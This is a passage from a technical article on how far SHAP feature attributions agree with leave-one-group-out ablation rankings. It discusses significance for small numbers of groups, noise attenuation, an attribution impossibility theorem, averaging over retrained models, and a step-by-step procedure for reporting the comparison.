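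Seven groups can be ranked in 5,040 orders. We calculate that 594 of these give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.54, so the two-sided p-value is 0.24. Kendall's τ for the same two rankings is 0.24, with a p-value of 0.56.

| Groups | Possible orders | Smallest ρ with a two-sided p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | None |
| 5 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.65 |
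| 20 | About 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.45 |

With four groups, even perfect agreement has a p-value of 0.08. A weak correlation can be statistically significant if it covers many items. The correlation of 0.26 for GPT-2 features, for example, has a p-value of about 0.005 because it covers 116 features, but SHAP still predicts the steering effects poorly.

A non-significant ρ does not show that the methods disagree. If we treat the seven share groups as a sample from many possible groups, an approximate 95 per cent interval for ρ runs from −0.4 to 0.9, which covers anything from mild opposition to strong agreement. Even if the correlation across all possible groups were 0.7, a sample of seven would give a significant result less than half the time.

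It is also debatable whether the seven groups are a sample, since they are all the groups in the model and 0.54 is the correlation between the SHAP and ablation lists for those groups. An analyst who cares only about this model still needs to know whether new data or another training run would give the same lists.

### Noise in the two rankings

Removing the size group lowered the A-share model's AUC by 0.0092, about a fifth of its margin over chance. The next four losses were 0.0051, 0.0037, 0.0032 and 0.0015, and removing either of the last two groups raised the AUC slightly. When Han and colleagues changed the number and depth of the trees and the learning rate, the full model's mean AUC ranged from 0.544 to 0.549. Five of the seven ablation effects are smaller than the width of that range.

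The 95 per cent interval for the full model's AUC is 0.532 to 0.563, so its standard error is about 0.008, nearly as large as the largest loss in AUC from removing a group. This standard error overstates the uncertainty in the losses, because much of it comes from some months being harder to predict than others, and a hard month affects the full and reduced models alike.

Paired resampling takes advantage of this. The analyst draws 55 months at random with replacement, calculates both models' mean AUC on those same months, records the difference, and repeats this many times. If the two models have equal standard errors $s$ and their monthly AUCs have a correlation $c$, the standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. If we assume a correlation of 0.95, it would be 0.0025. The loss for size would then be clearly distinguishable from zero, but turnover's lead of 0.0005 over momentum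 could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and Liao also use paired resampling, though to compare different kinds of model on the GPU data. Paired resampling captures the uncertainty from the test records but not from training, because the models are not retrained. The AUC of their full model differed by 0.0020 between two fits, which is more than half the smallest difference between neighbouring ablation losses, 0.0035. Measuring the variation from training requires training each model several times with different random seeds.

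Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, and a standard formula estimates by how much. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance across groups that reflects real differences. One can estimate it by measuring everything twice and correlating the two sets of scores. If SHAP has reliability $R_S$ and ablation has reliability $R_A$, then

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_S R_A}.$$

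If the two methods have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the square root of the product is 0.67. Perfect agreement between them would appear as a correlation of about 0.67 on average, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.54.

A reliability of 0.5 is plausible for the A-share ablations. The seven losses have a standard deviation of 0.0035, so if each had a standard error of 0.0025, noise would account for about half of their variance. The reliability would be closer to 0.75 if half of that noise came from the full model's AUC, which shifts all seven losses equally and so cannot change their order.

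The formula assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, and it is only approximate for ranks. The errors can be related if both measurements use the same full model. If that model has overfitted a group, the group's SHAP value rises and its ablation loss falls, which lowers ρ further. Zhang and Liao avoided this problem by taking their two rankings from independent fits.

The sorting experiment shows that a single training run can mislead. Over Ye's ten runs, ρ between gradients and ablation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64, and only three runs passed the threshold of 0.45 for 20 components. The mean was 0.27, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.09 to 0.46 by our calculation, so the two rankings agree slightly on average. Replacing each component's output with zero instead of its mean raised the average ρ to 0.34. For reversing sequences, ρ was between 0.59 and 0.82 in all nine runs.

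### When training decides which feature ranks first

SHAP rankings vary between runs partly because training can put weight on either of two near-copies. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive a limit on feature rankings from this. They consider features that fall into sets. Any two features in the same set have the same correlation $r$, between 0 and 1, and features in different sets are independent. They then define three properties that a ranking might have:

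- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature $j$ a larger attribution than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one of any two features above the other, with no ties.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in the same set, training can produce one model that gives $j$ the larger attribution and another that gives $k$ the larger attribution. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

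A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the model in which $k$ has the larger attribution, so it is not faithful to that model.

This argument depends entirely on the Rashomon property, not on the size of the correlation or the independence between sets. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning, but that check does not establish whether real models have the property. They show separately that models do have it when two features have interchangeable roles in the data and the learning algorithm treats them alike. Swapping the features in any model then gives another model that is just as accurate, with the two attributions exchanged. Either order is equally likely, so ranking such a pair from one model amounts to choosing the order at random.

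Real features rarely have exactly equal effects, and the evidence on slightly unequal ones is inconsistent. Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost models on simulated data and measured the flip rate, or how often two models rank a pair of features differently. When the features' coefficients differed by 0.2, the flip rate was zero at $r$ = 0.7. At $r$ = 0.9, one of the paper's tables gives 48 per cent for the same difference and another gives zero. Both tables give about 50 per cent for equal coefficients and zero for a difference of 1. The theorem therefore matters for features with nearly equal effects, but how close those effects must be is unclear from these results.

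The sets in the theorem depend on correlation and may not match the groups an analyst compares. The same proof applies to the analyst's groups when near-copies are split between them. When near-copies share a group, summing their signed SHAP values avoids the problem.

In the three-group example, ρ is −1 if the fitted model is $A + B + 0.5C$. If the fitted model is instead $2A + 0.5C$, which is almost equally accurate, SHAP ranks $A$ first, $C$ second and $B$ last, and by our calculation ρ is 0. The correlation therefore depends on which of the two models the analyst explains.

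Caraker and colleagues extend the theorem to conditional SHAP for features with equal effects and interchangeable causal roles. They tested this with the interventional mode of a SHAP package, which they acknowledge does not exactly implement conditional SHAP. Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that models with nearly equal predictions have similar conditional SHAP values, so any rank flips between such models would involve features with nearly equal values.

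### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them. In a simulation with ten features, correlated at 0.9 within sets, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate from 18.7 to 3.7 per cent. Recalculating one model's SHAP values on resampled cases left the flip rate at 18.8 per cent, because the variation comes from training.

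The number of models needed depends on how close two features are. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between their average attributions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. To get the order wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, one needs about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. For two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer data set, $\Delta/\sigma$ was about 0.15, which requires 120 models. If the features are exactly equal, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models is enough. The analyst should then report a tie, which gives up completeness.

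The same formula applies to random variation in ablation losses. If the difference between two groups' losses had a standard deviation of 0.002 across seeds, we calculate that separating turnover from momentum in the A-share model would take about 44 repetitions. Separating GPU model from job profile in the GPU study, where the gap is 0.0081, would take one. More seeds would not reduce the uncertainty from the limited test data.

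Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue for averaging the models' predictions and then scoring the combined model. Each model has some excess risk, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best possible model. Averaging importance scores over many models reduces the random variation in the scores but leaves the models' average excess risk unchanged. For squared error, the combined model has lower excess risk than that average whenever the models' predictions differ.

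Suppose the predictions of 25 models differ from the best prediction by independent errors, each with a variance of 0.04. The models' average excess risk is 0.04, and the combined model's is 0.04/25 = 0.0016. Leave-one-group-out ablation subtracts one model's loss from another's, so some of the excess risk may cancel even without combining models. Paillard and colleagues report that the combined model gave more accurate importance estimates, particularly for flexible models, on standard benchmarks and on protein data from the UK Biobank, a large health study.

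For SHAP, the two approaches differ only because of the absolute value. The signed SHAP values of an averaged model equal the average of the individual models' signed values, as long as the output being averaged is the one SHAP explains. Suppose half of the models give a useless input a weight of +0.25 and the other half give it −0.25. If the input has variance 1, averaging the mean absolute SHAP values gives 0.20, while the averaged model does not use the input and gives zero. Averaging predictions first would therefore remove some of the fitted noise that makes SHAP differ from ablation.

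The choice also depends on what is deployed. If the engineer plans to deploy one spam filter, the average loss over single models better predicts how much removing the embedding will hurt performance. The auditor has to explain the particular filter that blocked the message, which averaging over other filters would not do.

Averaging SHAP values does not remove the effect of redundancy on them. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) lists consistency under retraining and consistency under redundancy as separate requirements. The first means that an explanation should change little when a model's predictions change little. The second means that as one feature becomes a copy of another, the original should keep the score it would have without the copy. Averaged SHAP values can meet the first requirement and fail the second. $A$ and $B$ would each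 score about 0.80 every time, but the score of $B$ would rise to 1.56 after retraining without $A$.

### Reading high, low and negative values

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCIR* that leave-one-out losses and Shapley shares of explained variance are different quantities and need not rank features in the same order. A low ρ is therefore not in itself evidence that either method has failed, nor does a high ρ validate both.

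When groups are nearly independent and their effects are additive, ρ should be high, and in a linear model with normal inputs it should be 1. The planted-copies experiment fits this expectation, since Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the pair's leave-one-out credit from its Shapley credit once the correlation between the copies fell to 0.20. If ρ is low even though the groups are nearly independent, that points to noise, overfitting, interactions or the rule for combining features. A negative ρ could easily be chance, because two unrelated rankings of five groups give −0.5 or lower 22 per cent of the time.

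When groups are redundant, ρ can take almost any value. It is negative if the groups the model uses most can replace each other while the weaker groups have no substitute, as in the three-group example. It can also be high. In Zheng and Raskutti's chain of three inputs, we calculate a ρ of 0.87 between the Shapley values and the last-in contributions, although two of the inputs add nothing once the third is present. Redundancy lowers ρ only if it changes the order of the groups. A negative ρ does not prove redundancy, since the three-group ranking also reversed when $A$ and $B$ nearly cancelled.

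The coefficient also doesn't show which groups moved. Ninety of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven groups give exactly the A-share value of 0.54. In the actual rankings, momentum falls three places and size rises two. But ρ would be the same if momentum swapped places with fundamentals, valuation ratios swapped with the lowest-ranked group, and the other three groups, including size, didn't move. Han and colleagues' conclusions about size and turnover come from the individual ranks and losses, and ρ adds no support for them.

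### A procedure for reporting the comparison

These steps would make such a comparison easier to interpret. We use the A-share model as the example, and the compute estimates assume one model per test month.

1. **Fix the groups and the aggregation rule before looking at results.** State the value function and whether the group score uses signed or absolute sums. Otherwise an analyst could choose between 0.54 and 0.64 after seeing both.

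2. **Measure redundancy.** Predict the features in each group from all the other groups, and train a model on each group alone. The first check would show whether momentum and volatility can reconstruct turnover. The second would show whether turnover predicts returns without them. The single-group models would take 7 × 55 = 385 training runs.

3. **Repeat the training.** Train the full model and each of the seven reduced models with at least five seeds, and save all predictions. This takes 8 × 5 × 55 = 2,200 runs, which is feasible for models of 200 shallow trees. Calculate SHAP values for every full model. If the ablation rankings from different seeds correlate at only 0.5 with each other, nobody should expect them to correlate at 0.9 with SHAP.

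4. **Give an interval for ρ.** Draw test months with replacement, use the same months for every model, pick a seed at random, and recalculate both rankings and ρ. A thousand repetitions need no further training. For the GPU data, one would draw whole machines instead of single records, because jobs on the same machine are related. Resampling adds noise to scores that are already noisy, so these values of ρ will tend to centre below the original one. The interval describes uncertainty about these seven groups. If the claim extends to other possible groups, report the exact p-value as well.

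5. **List every group's two scores, their intervals and the gap between its ranks.** In the A-share model, momentum falls three places, valuation ratios two and turnover one, while size, fundamentals and the current month's return each rise two. Mark near-ties, such as the AUC losses of turnover and momentum, so that readers do not interpret a swap that chance could produce.

6. **Remove the suspected substitutes together and retrain.** The best candidates are groups that fall in the ablation ranking and that other groups predict well. Here one would test turnover with momentum, then both with volatility, and valuation ratios with size and fundamentals. Each combination takes 275 runs with five seeds. Compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses, using paired resampling for the difference.

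Researchers sometimes interpret the last comparison differently. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats non-additive losses as the signature of redundancy. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) reports that removing either of two features from a model that ranks candidate answers to maths problems barely changed performance, but removing both lowered it by 5.7 per cent. The paper interprets this as complementarity, meaning that the model relies on the two features in combination. Two features that can substitute for each other would explain the result better, because a model that needed both should have performed worse when either one was removed.
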